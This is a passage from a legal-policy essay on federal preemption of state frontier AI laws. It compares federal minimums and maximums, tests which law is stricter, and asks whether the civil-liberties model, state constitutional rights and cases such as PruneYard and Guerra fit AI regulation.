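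Nash is even more skeptical when an agency, rather than Congress, creates the gap, and suggests that Congress could bar agencies from displacing state law until they have issued a rule. The same precaution would matter in a frontier AI statute that left an agency to write the federal duties, because if the statute overrode state laws on the day it passed, developers might have no binding duties for years. A gap can also be limited to one subject. A statute that set a federal reporting deadline and barred all state laws on frontier AI would set a maximum for reporting, but it would displace state audit requirements without replacing them.

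### A test for "stricter"

Deciding which of two lists of duties is more stringent is harder than deciding which of two minimum wages is higher. One way to compare laws precisely is to define F as the set of all courses of action that federal law permits a company, and S as the set that state law permits. A company that must obey both laws can choose only courses of action that are in both F and S.

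A state law is stricter than the federal law if every way of obeying it also obeys the federal law, but the federal law also allows conduct that the state law forbids. It is laxer if the reverse is true. If the two laws allow no conduct in common, no company can obey both. If they allow some of the same conduct, but each also allows something the other forbids, neither is stricter.

Suppose federal law requires developers to report every serious incident within 15 days, and that one report serves both governments.

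| Relation of the two sets | Example of a state law | Under a federal minimum | Under a federal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter: S inside F | Report within 3 days | Report by day 3 | Report by day 15 |
| Laxer: S contains F | Report within 30 days | Report by day 15 | Report by day 15 |
| Impossible to combine: no overlap | No reports before day 20 | Report by day 15 | Report by day 15 |
| Not comparable: partial overlap | Report within 3 days, but only if someone died | Usually, report deaths by day 3 and everything else by day 15 | Report by day 15 |

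A maximum gives the company F in every row. A minimum gives it whatever F and S share, or F if they share nothing. The last row includes "usually" because the result depends on how Congress writes the minimum. Under a clause like the one in the Fair Labor Standards Act, which only stops companies from using federal law as an excuse for violating state law, both laws apply without anyone having to rank them. If the clause saved only state laws that were "more stringent", a developer could argue that a state law that can't be compared with the federal one doesn't qualify.

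The test leaves out penalties, so two laws with the same deadline count as equally strict even if one carries a fine of $1 million and the other $3 million. It can also miss a stricter deadline. If each government requires its own copy of the report, a developer that files only with New York complies with state law but not federal law, so even a three-day state deadline would not count as stricter. The HIPAA rules reduce this problem by comparing one state provision with one federal standard at a time. For AI laws, that would mean comparing the deadlines separately from the rules on who receives the report.

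### Where the test runs into trouble

When New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025, neither it nor California's law was stricter in every case on how soon developers had to report incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which also covers American state laws, describes the New York act as signed as requiring reports within 72 hours. A developer that reported an ordinary incident on day 10 would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's. One that reported an imminent danger to life after two days would have met New York's deadline but missed California's 24-hour one. Since its amendment, New York's act has been the stricter of the two on timing.

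If the original New York rule had been a federal minimum, comparing it with California's law one provision at a time would have worked well. California's 24-hour rule would have stayed in force, and the federal 72-hour rule would have applied to everything else. Under a comparison of the laws as wholes, someone would have had to decide whether California's faster warning about the worst incidents outweighed its slower warning about the rest.

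Disclosure is harder, because a stricter rule may not be a safer one. Suppose federal law requires developers to report flaws confidentially and lets them choose whether to publish the details. One state requires publication within a week, so that customers and other developers can protect themselves. Another forbids publication until the developer has fixed the flaw, so that attackers cannot exploit it. Each state permits less than federal law does, so both laws are stricter and a federal minimum would let both stand. Yet a developer that needs a month to fix the flaw could not obey both. A federal minimum settles conflicts between state and federal law but not between the laws of two states.

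Congress could reduce the problem by specifying which direction counts as stricter on each subject. Under the HIPAA rules for medical records, a state law is more stringent if it allows less disclosure to outsiders or more disclosure to the patient. An AI statute could likewise treat a state law as stricter if it requires fuller reports to the government, but not if it requires publishing a flaw before it is fixed.

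Some safety goals work against each other. Outside testers may find dangerous abilities that a developer missed, but each person given access to a model's weights creates another opportunity for theft. If a federal rule limited access to 50 people and a state rule required at least ten of them to be independent testers, a developer could obey both by admitting 40 employees and ten testers. Neither rule is stricter, and which one protects the public better depends on whether theft or an undetected danger is the bigger threat. We can't determine that by comparing what each rule allows.

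Privacy and public health conflict in a similar way under HIPAA, so its rules exempt some state laws from the test of which law is stricter. State laws that require doctors to report disease, child abuse, births or deaths remain in force even though they reveal information about patients. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also exempt a state law that serves a compelling public health or safety need, after weighing that need against the intrusion on privacy.

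### Buzbee's argument and his critics

A federal minimum guards against too little protection, and a maximum guards against too much. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that the important difference is who can still act afterwards. Under a minimum, state legislatures, agencies and juries can all add protection. He calls a maximum a "unitary federal choice" because one institution decides and the others lose the power to revisit the question. He expects that institution to make mistakes, since legislatures and agencies are slow to act, work from incomplete or outdated information, and may be captured by the industries they regulate. Lawsuits can bring out facts that regulators never saw, because the people involved have different incentives.

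His argument is strongest when federal rules are too lax. If Congress sets a minimum too low, a state can correct the mistake for its own residents, but if the minimum is too high, states can't correct it, just as they couldn't under a maximum. Frontier AI law could be too lax or too strict. A list of dangers written in 2026 may omit a serious one that appears in 2028, and states could fill that gap only under a minimum. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold of 10^26 operations may eventually cover ordinary models, and under either design only the federal government could relieve their developers of the federal duties.

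Advocates of free markets reply, as Buzbee acknowledges, that a maximum is meant to end the debate so that manufacturers can plan with confidence. Michael Greve reviews the book containing Buzbee's later chapter in *Preemption Choice*, and complains that its contributors quickly dismiss the benefits of uniformity and economies of scale. Without a maximum, a company that sells nationwide would answer to at least 51 regulators, whose demands add up and whose incentives may be poor. In *Against Preemption*, Hills (2007) reports two related objections, that jurors lack expertise and that states tend to push costs onto their neighbors. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) made the second point in comments to the Justice Department, arguing that states with large economies project their policy preferences onto the whole country.

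In an earlier article, *Federal Preemption: James Madison, Call Your Office*, Greve wrote that such theories let the strictest regulator govern every transaction, as if more regulation were always better. He is right that the strictest rule governs a product sold in one version nationwide. Each new state law can only narrow what a developer may do, so a developer that releases one model everywhere must satisfy the strictest rule on each subject. The state frontier laws have so far put little of this pressure on the models themselves, since they mainly require plans and reports. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that the ones that passed largely follow what companies already do.

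A weaker charge is that Buzbee must think more regulation is always better. His argument requires only that federal rules will sometimes be too lax and that someone should be able to fix them. He also concedes that maximums are sometimes appropriate. But a free-market critic can accept these points and still prefer a maximum, on the view that fifty legislatures adding rules will do more damage than Congress leaving a gap. Londono (2026) took roughly that position in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an October 2026 Cato Institute commentary on Senator Cantwell's frontier AI framework, and called a regulatory patchwork costly, confusing and self-defeating.

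### Who decides which law is stricter

Two wage figures are easy to compare, but other standards are harder, and Congress has sometimes given the comparison to an agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decides whether a state's financial privacy law gives greater protection than the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, on its own initiative or when any interested party asks. The Federal Trade Commission had this task until Congress transferred it in a 2010 law. An agency ruling can settle the question without a lawsuit in each state, but agencies sometimes change their positions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the Bureau withdrew its 2022 and 2023 guidance on the notices lenders must send when they use complex models to make adverse credit decisions.

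HHS said in archived guidance that it would not determine whether a state medical privacy law was "more stringent" than HIPAA, because the exception for such laws already exists and nobody needs to apply for it. A hospital's lawyers therefore make the first judgment, and courts decide if someone challenges it. In 2013, according to summaries collected in vLex's *General rule and exceptions*, a federal appeals court found a Florida law on releasing the records of deceased nursing home residents less protective than HIPAA and held that federal law displaced it.

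Which law applies before anyone decides whether a state rule is preempted can matter just as much. A state that wants a stricter medical device rule must wait for the Secretary of Health and Human Services to publish a regulation allowing it, after public notice and a chance for a hearing, so delay favors the manufacturer. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a state privacy law stands unless it is inconsistent with the federal one, so delay tends to favor the state.

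Under the state frontier laws, state officials make a similar comparison before they accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own. Suppose Congress set a 15-day reporting deadline as the minimum standard and told a federal agency to decide which state laws gave greater protection. If the agency ruled that New York's 72-hour deadline was not more protective, New York would lose that deadline unless a court reversed the ruling. If the agency ruled that it was more protective, New York officials would still decide whether a developer could file only the federal report.

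## How states grant broader civil liberties than the federal Constitution

Congress chooses between a minimum and a maximum each time it writes a statute. In the civil-liberties model, the federal Constitution sets the minimum, and states can exceed it because state courts have final authority over state law, as the U.S. Supreme Court does over federal law.

### How the Bill of Rights came to bind the states

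The Bill of Rights originally restrained only the federal government. Justice William Brennan (1977) recounted in his Harvard Law Review article *State Constitutions and the Protection of Individual Rights* that James Madison also proposed an amendment to bar the states from infringing freedom of speech, press and conscience or the right to a jury in criminal cases. The House approved it, but the Senate rejected it.

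The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868, forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property "without due process of law". In 1897 the Supreme Court began to hold that this guarantee includes specific rights from the Bill of Rights, starting with the right to compensation when the government takes property. Lawyers call this process incorporation, and it was slow at first. The Court applied the ban on unreasonable searches to the states in 1949 but did not require state courts to exclude illegally obtained evidence until 1961. Between 1962 and 1969 it extended nine more guarantees to the states, including the rights to a lawyer, to silence and to an impartial jury. A few guarantees in the Bill of Rights, such as the right to a jury in civil lawsuits, still bind only the federal government.

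No state can opt out of or reduce an incorporated right, even if its legislators think the right is too broad. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down a Hawaii law that banned carrying guns onto private property open to the public, such as a shop, without the owner's express permission. Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Hawaii Gun Restrictions* reports that the law violated the Second and Fourteenth Amendments. The justices split 6–3 along ideological lines, according to NPR's *Supreme Court bars 'vampire rules' on gun ownership* (2026).

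### Brennan and Sutton

Brennan had been a state judge in New Jersey from 1949 to 1956, and could remember only three cases from those years, out of hundreds, that depended on federal law. By the 1960s the Supreme Court was expanding federal rights so quickly that lawyers had little reason to argue from state law. In the 1970s the Court began to pull back. It held, for example, that police may make an arrest without a warrant even when they could easily have obtained one, and that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in their bank records. Brennan disagreed with many of these rulings and urged state courts to provide the protection the Court had not.

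Brennan's legal argument rested partly on history. Each right in the federal Bill of Rights had appeared in at least one state constitution before the federal Constitution existed, and the drafters of the Bill of Rights borrowed from the states. State guarantees are therefore not copies of the federal ones, and a Supreme Court decision about the federal text does not settle what a similar state text means. State judges should follow such a decision only if its reasoning persuades them. Brennan thought American federalism provides "a double source of protection", so state courts should do more when federal courts do less. He also pointed out that the Supreme Court had justified closing federal courts to some claims by saying that state courts could be trusted to protect people's rights.

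Jeffrey Sutton, a judge on the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, took up the cause four decades later in a book called *51 Imperfect Solutions*. In an extract published in *Change Agents*, Sutton (2018) complains that most lawyers challenge a state law under only one constitution when they could use both the federal and the state one. In fifteen years on the bench, he could recall only one case in which the challenger seriously argued both. Lawyers have an incentive to prefer the federal claim because a win at the U.S. Supreme Court binds the whole country, while a win at a state supreme court binds one state.

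Brennan wanted more protection for individuals, while Sutton is mainly concerned with how much power the Supreme Court holds. Sutton told law students he hoped for a "détente" in which the justices would create fewer new rights, and that people might accept this more easily if state courts interpreted their own constitutions more actively. He admitted the idea "may be a little dreamy", according to *Sixth Circuit Judge Explores Imperfect Approach to Constitutional Law*. He also wants state judges to decide state constitutional claims before federal ones, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theories of State Constitutional Interpretation* notes.

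Sutton does not expect independent state judges to always favor more rights. In a later book, he disputes the common view that state courts may read their own constitutions more broadly than the federal one but never more narrowly, and his argument changed the mind of the reviewer in the Federalist Society's *Book Review*. A narrow reading of a state clause does not lower the federal minimum. A defendant who loses the state claim can still win the federal one, and a state court must apply whichever rule protects the defendant more. *State v. Greene*, a 1979 Oregon Supreme Court case about vehicle searches, states this duty directly.

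### How a state ruling escapes federal review

Suppose a police officer in New Jersey stops a driver and, without arresting her, asks to look in her trunk. She agrees because she does not know she may refuse, and the officer finds stolen goods. Can prosecutors use them against her?

Under the federal Constitution, prosecutors can use stolen goods that police find in a driver's car if she was not in custody and consented voluntarily to the search, even if she did not know she could refuse. The Supreme Court set this rule in 1973. New Jersey's highest court considered the same question in *State v. Johnson*. It accepted that the federal ruling settled the federal claim, but the New Jersey constitution has its own ban on unreasonable searches, with identical wording. No lawyer in the case had relied on that ban, so the judges raised it themselves and invited argument. They held that consent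 to a search is valid only if the person knows they can refuse, and that the prosecution must prove the person knew. In New Jersey, the driver could probably keep the stolen goods out of her trial.

The U.S. Supreme Court could not reverse this result, because it rests on an adequate and independent state ground. The ground is adequate because the state constitution alone is enough to exclude the evidence, and independent because its meaning does not depend on federal law. If the justices restated the federal rule, the New Jersey court would still exclude the evidence, so their opinion would be merely advisory, and federal courts do not issue advisory opinions.

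State court opinions are often less clear about which constitution the court relied on. Sheriff's deputies in Michigan saw a hunting knife on the floor of David Long's car, searched the interior for weapons, and found marijuana there and then in the trunk. The state's highest court held the search illegal. Its opinion cited the state constitution twice but otherwise discussed only federal cases. Long argued that the two citations were enough to prevent the U.S. Supreme Court from reviewing the decision.

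Since *Michigan v. Long* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court has assumed that a state court thought federal law required its result if the decision seems to rest mainly on federal law, or mixes federal and state law, and does not make an independent state ground clear. A state court can avoid this assumption with a "plain statement" that it cites federal cases only for guidance. The Michigan Supreme Court's opinion had no such statement, so the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed it, upheld the search of the car's interior and sent the case back for a decision on the search of the trunk.

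The Court presented the rule in *Long* as a replacement for its inconsistent earlier practices. When the basis of a state decision was unclear, it had sometimes dismissed the case, sometimes asked the state court to explain itself and sometimes studied state law on its own. Schnurer, in a law review article, describes a sharper change, in which the Court reversed an earlier presumption that a state ground was independent. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that the Court had no need to review a state decision that had denied nobody a federal right. The majority answered that state courts handled more than 12 million criminal cases in 1982, compared with about 32,700 in federal courts, and were producing a large body of federal law that needed to be uniform. State judges who really are applying their own constitution can satisfy *Long* by saying so in a sentence or two.

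### The federal text stays federal

A state court that wants to protect people more than the federal Constitution does has to do so under state law. Police in Klamath Falls, Oregon, arrested a man named Hass over stolen bicycles and read him his rights. On the drive to find one of the bicycles, he asked to call a lawyer. The officer told him to wait until they reached the office. Hass then pointed out the houses where the thefts had happened. At trial he testified that he did not know where the houses were. The prosecution called the officer back to contradict him, and the jury convicted Hass.

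In *Oregon v. Hass* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a state may restrict its police more than the federal Constitution requires "as a matter of its own law", but may not read into the federal Constitution restrictions that the Court has declined to impose. Oregon's highest court had held that an officer's testimony about a suspect's statements violated the federal Constitution. The justices reversed because they had already held, in *Harris v. New York* (1971), that prosecutors may use statements taken without proper warnings to challenge a defendant's testimony, though not as direct proof of guilt. The Arkansas Supreme Court later made the same mistake, and the U.S. Supreme Court reversed its decision in *Arkansas v. Sullivan* (2001).

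California's supreme court reached much the same result as Oregon's, but its ruling stood because it relied on the state constitution. It held that prosecutors may not use statements taken without warnings to contradict a defendant who testifies. It called the contrary federal decision "not persuasive authority" in California prosecutions and stressed its own responsibility to define Californians' rights under their constitution. Prosecutors could therefore use such a statement to contradict a defendant's testimony in a New York court but not in a California one.

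Brennan collected other examples. Michigan guaranteed suspects a lawyer at any pretrial lineup or photographic identification. South Dakota and Maine guaranteed jury trials even for petty offenses. California protected bank records from informal disclosure to the police before the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the federal Constitution did not. The California ruling survived because it interpreted the state's own constitution, and it makes no difference which court decides first.

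### Broader remedies

States have more freedom over remedies than over the meaning of federal rights. A Minnesota jury convicted Stephen Danforth after seeing a witness's taped statement. The Supreme Court later strengthened the right to cross-examine witnesses in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), and Danforth argued that the tape should have been kept out. But an earlier case, *Teague v. Lane*, generally stops federal courts from applying new rules of criminal procedure to convictions that are already final, and Minnesota's highest court thought that *Teague* bound it too.

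In *Danforth v. Minnesota* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held, seven to two, that state courts may apply a new decision to old convictions even when federal courts would not. According to the ABA Journal, Justice Stevens wrote that refusing to apply a decision to old cases does not mean the right did not exist at the time of the trial, only that federal courts will not provide a remedy. The ruling is consistent with *Hass*, because Minnesota would be enforcing the federal right exactly as the Supreme Court had defined it, but for more people.

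### When one person's right burdens another's

In the search cases, the broader state right limits the state's own police and prosecutors. Cases are harder when the state right limits a private person who also has federal rights.

Some high school students were collecting signatures against a United Nations resolution on Zionism at the PruneYard, a private shopping center in Campbell, California. A security guard told them to leave because the center allowed no political activity. The students had no federal claim, since the Supreme Court had held in 1972 and again in 1976 that the First Amendment gives people no right to speak on a shopping center owner's property. But California's supreme court held that the state constitution protected their petitioning, as long as they did it reasonably.

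The owner, Fred Sahadi, took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court. The justices could not question how California had interpreted its own constitution, but they could decide whether that interpretation violated Sahadi's federal rights. He claimed that the state had taken his right to exclude people without paying him for it, and was forcing him to provide a forum for other people's speech.

In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Sahadi, the shopping center's owner. It held that its earlier decisions did not limit a state's right to adopt "individual liberties more expansive than those conferred by the Federal Constitution". The Court agreed that California had literally taken something from Sahadi, but said that limiting an owner's right to exclude people is not always a taking that requires payment. The PruneYard covered 21 acres and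 was open to everyone, Sahadi could still regulate when, where and how people collected signatures, and nothing suggested that the students' petitioning would reduce the property's value. His speech claim failed because shoppers were unlikely to attribute the students' views to him, the state had not chosen the message, and he could put up a sign disowning it.

These reasons depend on the facts, so the result might differ for another property. Justice Powell wrote separately that an owner could have a First Amendment right to refuse speakers in other circumstances, according to the encyclopedia entry *Pruneyard Shopping Center v. Robbins*. A small shop with one counter would have a stronger case, as would a business whose customers might assume it agreed with the speaker.

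Property owners recently tried to have *PruneYard* overruled. The activist Alex Salazar wanted to hand out flyers at two malls in Redlands, California, urging men not to pay child support. The owners refused, and in December 2025 a state appeals court ruled for him. Pacific Legal Foundation (2026), which represented the owners, argued that California was compelling them to support speech they opposed and taking control of their property without payment. Their petition relied on *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court called forced subsidies for private speech a serious burden on First Amendment rights, as the legal blog post *New cert petition time for PruneYard to go* (2026) explains. On October 5, 2026, the justices declined to hear the case, an outcome the Washington Legal Foundation regretted in *Majestic Realty v. Salazar* (2026). The denial leaves *PruneYard* in force but does not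 endorse it.

Hawaii's gun law and California's speech rule both changed what private business owners could expect from visitors. Hawaii's law failed because it infringed a right that the federal Constitution gives visitors, while California's rule survived because the justices found that it did not violate the owner's federal rights. A state that expands one person's rights must still leave everyone else with the federal minimum.

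### Objections to the model

When state judges reject the Supreme Court's reading of identical words, critics accuse them of choosing the result before the reasons. Brennan denied that the Supreme Court is necessarily wrong or that its dissents, including his own, are always right. He wrote that state judges should follow well-reasoned federal decisions and reject the rest. But his article does not fully answer the charge, because it also praises state courts whose "manifest purpose is to expand constitutional protections", and a court with that purpose has taken a side before hearing the case. The historical argument is stronger, because a state guarantee that came first need not change meaning whenever the Supreme Court reinterprets the federal version. Sutton's proposal to decide state claims first would also help, since a court could not then present its own constitution as an escape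 from a federal ruling it had just applied. Its judges would still know the federal precedents, though.

A more practical objection is that many state courts never use their freedom. They interpret their constitutions in "lockstep" with the federal one, adopting the Supreme Court's reading of similar clauses on searches, due process and the right to a lawyer. The Harvard Law Review's survey *State Constitutional Law* finds that the practice has persisted despite vehement criticism, though some state courts have begun to reject it. Where it prevails, the federal minimum is in practice also the maximum. Critics tend to overlook that lockstep gives police officers and trial judges only one rule to learn. But it also exposes state decisions to federal review, because under *Long* a court that believes federal law dictates the result has no independent state ground.

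Voters can also undo what state judges have done. Sutton lists easy amendment among the reasons lawyers think less of state constitutions, along with their length, the election of judges and lockstep interpretation. In 1982 California voters approved Proposition 8, which stopped courts from excluding most relevant evidence in criminal cases unless the federal Constitution required it. As a result, the state supreme court held six years later that prosecutors could again use statements taken without warnings to contradict a defendant. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Long* that Michigan's constitution sets a higher standard than the federal one for searches in general but applies only the federal standard to narcotics that police seize away from a home.

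Defenders of state constitutions can reply that easy amendment also lets voters add rights. As John Dinan notes in his introduction to Brennan's article, some state constitutions explicitly protect privacy or a "clean and healthful environment", rights with no counterpart in the federal text. Voters can also remove protections, but only those the state had added. Californians lost the state rule against using certain statements to contradict a defendant's testimony, but the federal Constitution still barred prosecutors from using those statements as direct proof of guilt.

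State protections also do not bind federal officials. Flaherty pointed out in *States' Rights' Are Our Rights, Too* that state police who find evidence their own courts would exclude can hand the case to federal prosecutors, who may be able to use it in federal court. In the New Jersey example, the driver's protection would depend on whether her conduct was also a federal crime and whether a federal prosecutor wanted the case.

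## Does the civil-liberties model fit AI regulation?

The argument for treating AI law like civil liberties has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The federal Constitution sets a minimum of protection, and states may exceed it.
2. A state that adds protection takes nothing from anyone that federal law guarantees.
3. AI safety laws protect people in the same way that constitutional rights do.
4. Therefore, states should be free to exceed a federal AI rule.

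The analogy is persuasive only if the reasons for letting states exceed the constitutional minimum also apply to AI rules. When New Jersey gave drivers a broader right against car searches, the burden fell on its own police and prosecutors, the effects stayed within the state, and the rule plainly protected drivers better. A state AI law may lack some or all of these features.

### A minimum that Congress can change

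The federal Constitution sets a minimum for civil liberties, but it does not guarantee that states may always go further than federal law. The Supremacy Clause places valid federal statutes above state constitutions as well as state legislation. If California voters amended their constitution to cap air fares, the Airline Deregulation Act would override the amendment. States have wide freedom to protect criminal defendants partly because Congress has little power over how a state tries people under its own criminal law. Congress has far more power over companies that sell AI models across the country.

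The constitutional minimum is also much harder to change. Congress cannot lower it by statute, and an amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states. Congress can replace a statutory minimum by passing another law, and it can set a maximum instead, as it did for medical devices. The comparison with civil liberties is therefore at most a reason for Congress to let states exceed a federal AI rule, and it gives states no legal right to do so.

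In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Frazier (2025) denied that states have any such role in frontier AI. Frazier argued that regulating frontier models belongs "squarely and exclusively" to the national government because advanced AI may help people build biological weapons, and that inaction by Congress does not invite the states to step in. The evidence is mostly historical. Before the Constitution, for example, New York charged fees to ships passing through its waters, and the founders gave Congress power over commerce partly to stop such practices.

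That history explains why Congress can act, but not why states should lose their authority before it does. Under the ordinary rule, as Rubenstein states it, federal law can preempt state law but the absence of federal law cannot. Courts do strike down some state laws on subjects Congress has not addressed, chiefly under the dormant Commerce Clause, but that limit is much narrower than a ban on state regulation of frontier models.

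### Companies have federal rights too

Constitutional rights mostly restrain governments. The losing party in the New Jersey search case was the state, which has no constitutional right to search anyone's trunk. AI laws mostly restrain private companies, which do have constitutional rights.

Elon Musk's company xAI relied on those rights in April 2026, when it sued to block a 2024 Colorado law that required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to guard against discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes AI systems as "instruments of enlightenment and free expression", and LexisNexis (2026) summarizes the company's main argument as being that an AI model is itself expression protected by the First Amendment. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*,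 xAI also alleged that the law regulated businesses outside Colorado, was too vague and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* explains. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The privacy group EPIC thought the change might leave nothing for the court to decide.

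xAI made a similar claim against Minnesota, which banned "nudification" tools, software that adds realistic nudity to a picture of a person. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department again supported the company, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. A federal judge refused an injunction on September 4. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the ruling mainly to xAI's delay, since it sued about three months after the law passed, and to the lack of irreparable harm. The judge also found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI has appealed. A ruling based on delay says little about whether the First Amendment protects an image generator.

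These suits resemble *PruneYard*, in which the Supreme Court upheld California's broader speech right only after finding that it did not violate the shopping center owner's federal rights. Courts therefore have to check, for each state law, the premise that added protection takes nothing from anyone. Many laws will pass, because companies have no general constitutional right to avoid safety rules. A law that forces a company to publish something, or that restricts what its model may produce, is more open to challenge.

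However, constitutional objections of this kind do not favor a federal maximum. If the First Amendment bars a state from making developers publish their safety plans, it bars Congress too, because the objection is to the requirement itself.

Federal statutory rights are different, because their content depends on whether Congress chooses a minimum or a maximum. New York's 72-hour rule would take a federal right from developers only if Congress had set a 15-day deadline and barred states from setting a shorter one. Someone who says that stricter state laws deprive no one of a federal guarantee has assumed that Congress will choose a minimum, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

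### How Title VII leaves room for state law

Civil-rights statutes are a closer parallel than the Constitution, because they bind private firms and often let states demand more. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, religion and similar characteristics. In *California Federal Savings & Loan Association v. Guerra* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far a state could go beyond Title VII when a company claimed that federal law overrode the state's.

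The dispute began in 1976, when the Court held that a disability insurance plan could leave out pregnancy without discriminating by sex. Congress reversed that result in the Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978, which required employers to treat women affected by pregnancy "the same" as other people with a similar ability or inability to work. The same year, California passed a law requiring employers to allow up to four months of unpaid leave for disability caused by pregnancy or childbirth. The state commission that interpreted the law said that the employer must also give the woman her old job back or, if business necessity had made that impossible, make a good-faith effort to find her a similar one.

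Lillian Garland was a receptionist at California Federal, a savings and loan association based in Los Angeles. She went on pregnancy leave in January 1982. When she was ready to return in April, the company told her it had filled her job and had no similar opening. Its policy allowed unpaid leave for any disability but did not guarantee a job afterward. Garland complained to the state, which charged the company with breaking California's law. The company rehired her as a receptionist that November, but it also joined two business groups in a federal lawsuit to have the state law declared void.

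The employers read "the same" literally. They argued that if a man with a broken leg had no right to his old job, federal law did not allow a pregnant woman to have one. The trial judge agreed, reasoning that a company that obeyed California's law could face discrimination suits from temporarily disabled men. The appeals court reversed, holding that Congress had set "a floor beneath which pregnancy disability benefits may not drop" rather than a ceiling.

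Two clauses of the Civil Rights Act governed the case. Section 708 provides that Title VII does not "relieve any person from any liability, duty, penalty, or punishment" imposed by state law, unless that law purports to "require or permit" something Title VII makes unlawful. Section 1104, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Construction of provisions not to exclude operation of State laws*, applies to the whole act. It disclaims any intent to occupy the field and preserves state laws unless they are "inconsistent with any of the purposes of this Act" or with one of its provisions.

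The Supreme Court ruled for California by six votes to three. Justice Marshall's majority opinion gave two reasons. First, Congress had not meant to forbid better treatment for pregnant workers. It had collected extensive evidence of discrimination against them and had hardly discussed favoring them. It also knew that states such as Connecticut and Montana already required pregnancy leave, and gave no sign of wanting to displace those laws. Second, even if federal law required identical treatment, an employer could obey both laws by giving comparable leave to every disabled worker. The employers' lawyer conceded that this was "theoretically possible".

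Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought section 708 was enough to decide the case. He reasoned that California's law did not require or permit any employer to refuse equal treatment to other disabled workers, so federal law could not displace it, whatever the Pregnancy Discrimination Act meant. He called the two sections "anti-preemption provisions".

Justice White, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Powell, dissented. He thought the words of the 1978 act did not allow preferential treatment. He also objected to the idea that employers could comply with both laws by extending the leave to everyone. California had required leave only for pregnancy, and members of Congress had repeatedly promised that the federal act would not force any company to start a new benefit program. Together, the two laws would force companies to start one, which neither legislature had voted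 for.

White's objection would matter in AI law too. Suppose a federal statute required developers to give every state the same safety information at the same time, and New York required a report within 72 hours. Developers would have to report to all fifty states within 72 hours, although Congress set no deadline and New York sought the report only for itself. A drafter could avoid this by saying that the federal duty of equal treatment does not apply to reports that one state requires.

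*Guerra* shows that a federal minimum can bind private firms and still leave states free to add duties, even when a company claims that those duties conflict with federal law. A clause copied from section 708 into a frontier AI statute would probably preserve New York's 72-hour deadline and the Illinois audit, since neither requires or permits anything that a typical federal reporting duty would forbid. The clause would preempt a state law that expressly excused developers from filing federal reports but not one that was silent about them, because the *Guerra* majority read "permit" to cover only laws that expressly approve an unlawful practice.

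But Garland won because the Civil Rights Act preserved state law in two places. A statute worded like the medical-device clause could have produced the opposite result. The case is good evidence that Congress can apply the civil-liberties model to private companies, and that employers have operated under it for decades. It does not show that Congress must apply the model, or that it suits products as well as workplaces. California's law gave Garland a right to her job without changing the leave that employers owed workers in other states.

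### One state's rule and everyone's model

Spillover, the effect of one state's law on people elsewhere, is the most serious difference between AI development and the civil-liberties cases. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions, even on farms in other states. Frazier argues that this ruling should not help states that want to regulate AI training, because "a pig is a pig", but a model trained to satisfy one state's rules will differ from a model trained to satisfy another's. Developers cannot afford fifty training runs, each of which may last months. They would make one model that met the strictest states' demands, and people in other states would receive it without having voted for those demands.

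This difference is real, since New Jersey's rule on car searches has no effect on the police in Ohio, and *PruneYard* affected only shopping centers in California. But Frazier's argument applies to rules about training, and the state frontier laws contain few of those. A developer can file a report in New York without changing the model it sells in Ohio. California's vetoed SB 1047 came closer to the problem Frazier describes, because its "kill switch" requirement would have affected how developers designed their systems for all customers.

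Developers can also comply with many rules about the use of AI without retraining their models. A company that offers image editing online could block a feature for users in Minnesota. It could not do this if it published its model weights, because anyone could then run the model anywhere. In that case, a use restriction could have the same national effect as a rule about training.

Congress has dealt with this difference before. The Center for American Progress (2025), which wants states to keep their authority over AI, offers the Clean Air Act as a model. But the act makes an exception for new cars, limiting state power over products that manufacturers design for a national market, so the comparison may support less state authority than its supporters want. Bullock (2025) recounts in *AI Federalism* that a 1935 law similarly put interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity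 under a federal commission and left retail sales to the states. Such a division for AI would let states go further in regulating how employers, schools or hospitals use a model, but restrict their power over how a developer trains it.

Courts and Congress can also limit spillover between states without a federal maximum. The dormant Commerce Clause gives courts some power to strike down state laws that burden other states, and Congress can preempt the particular rules that cause the problem while leaving the rest in place.

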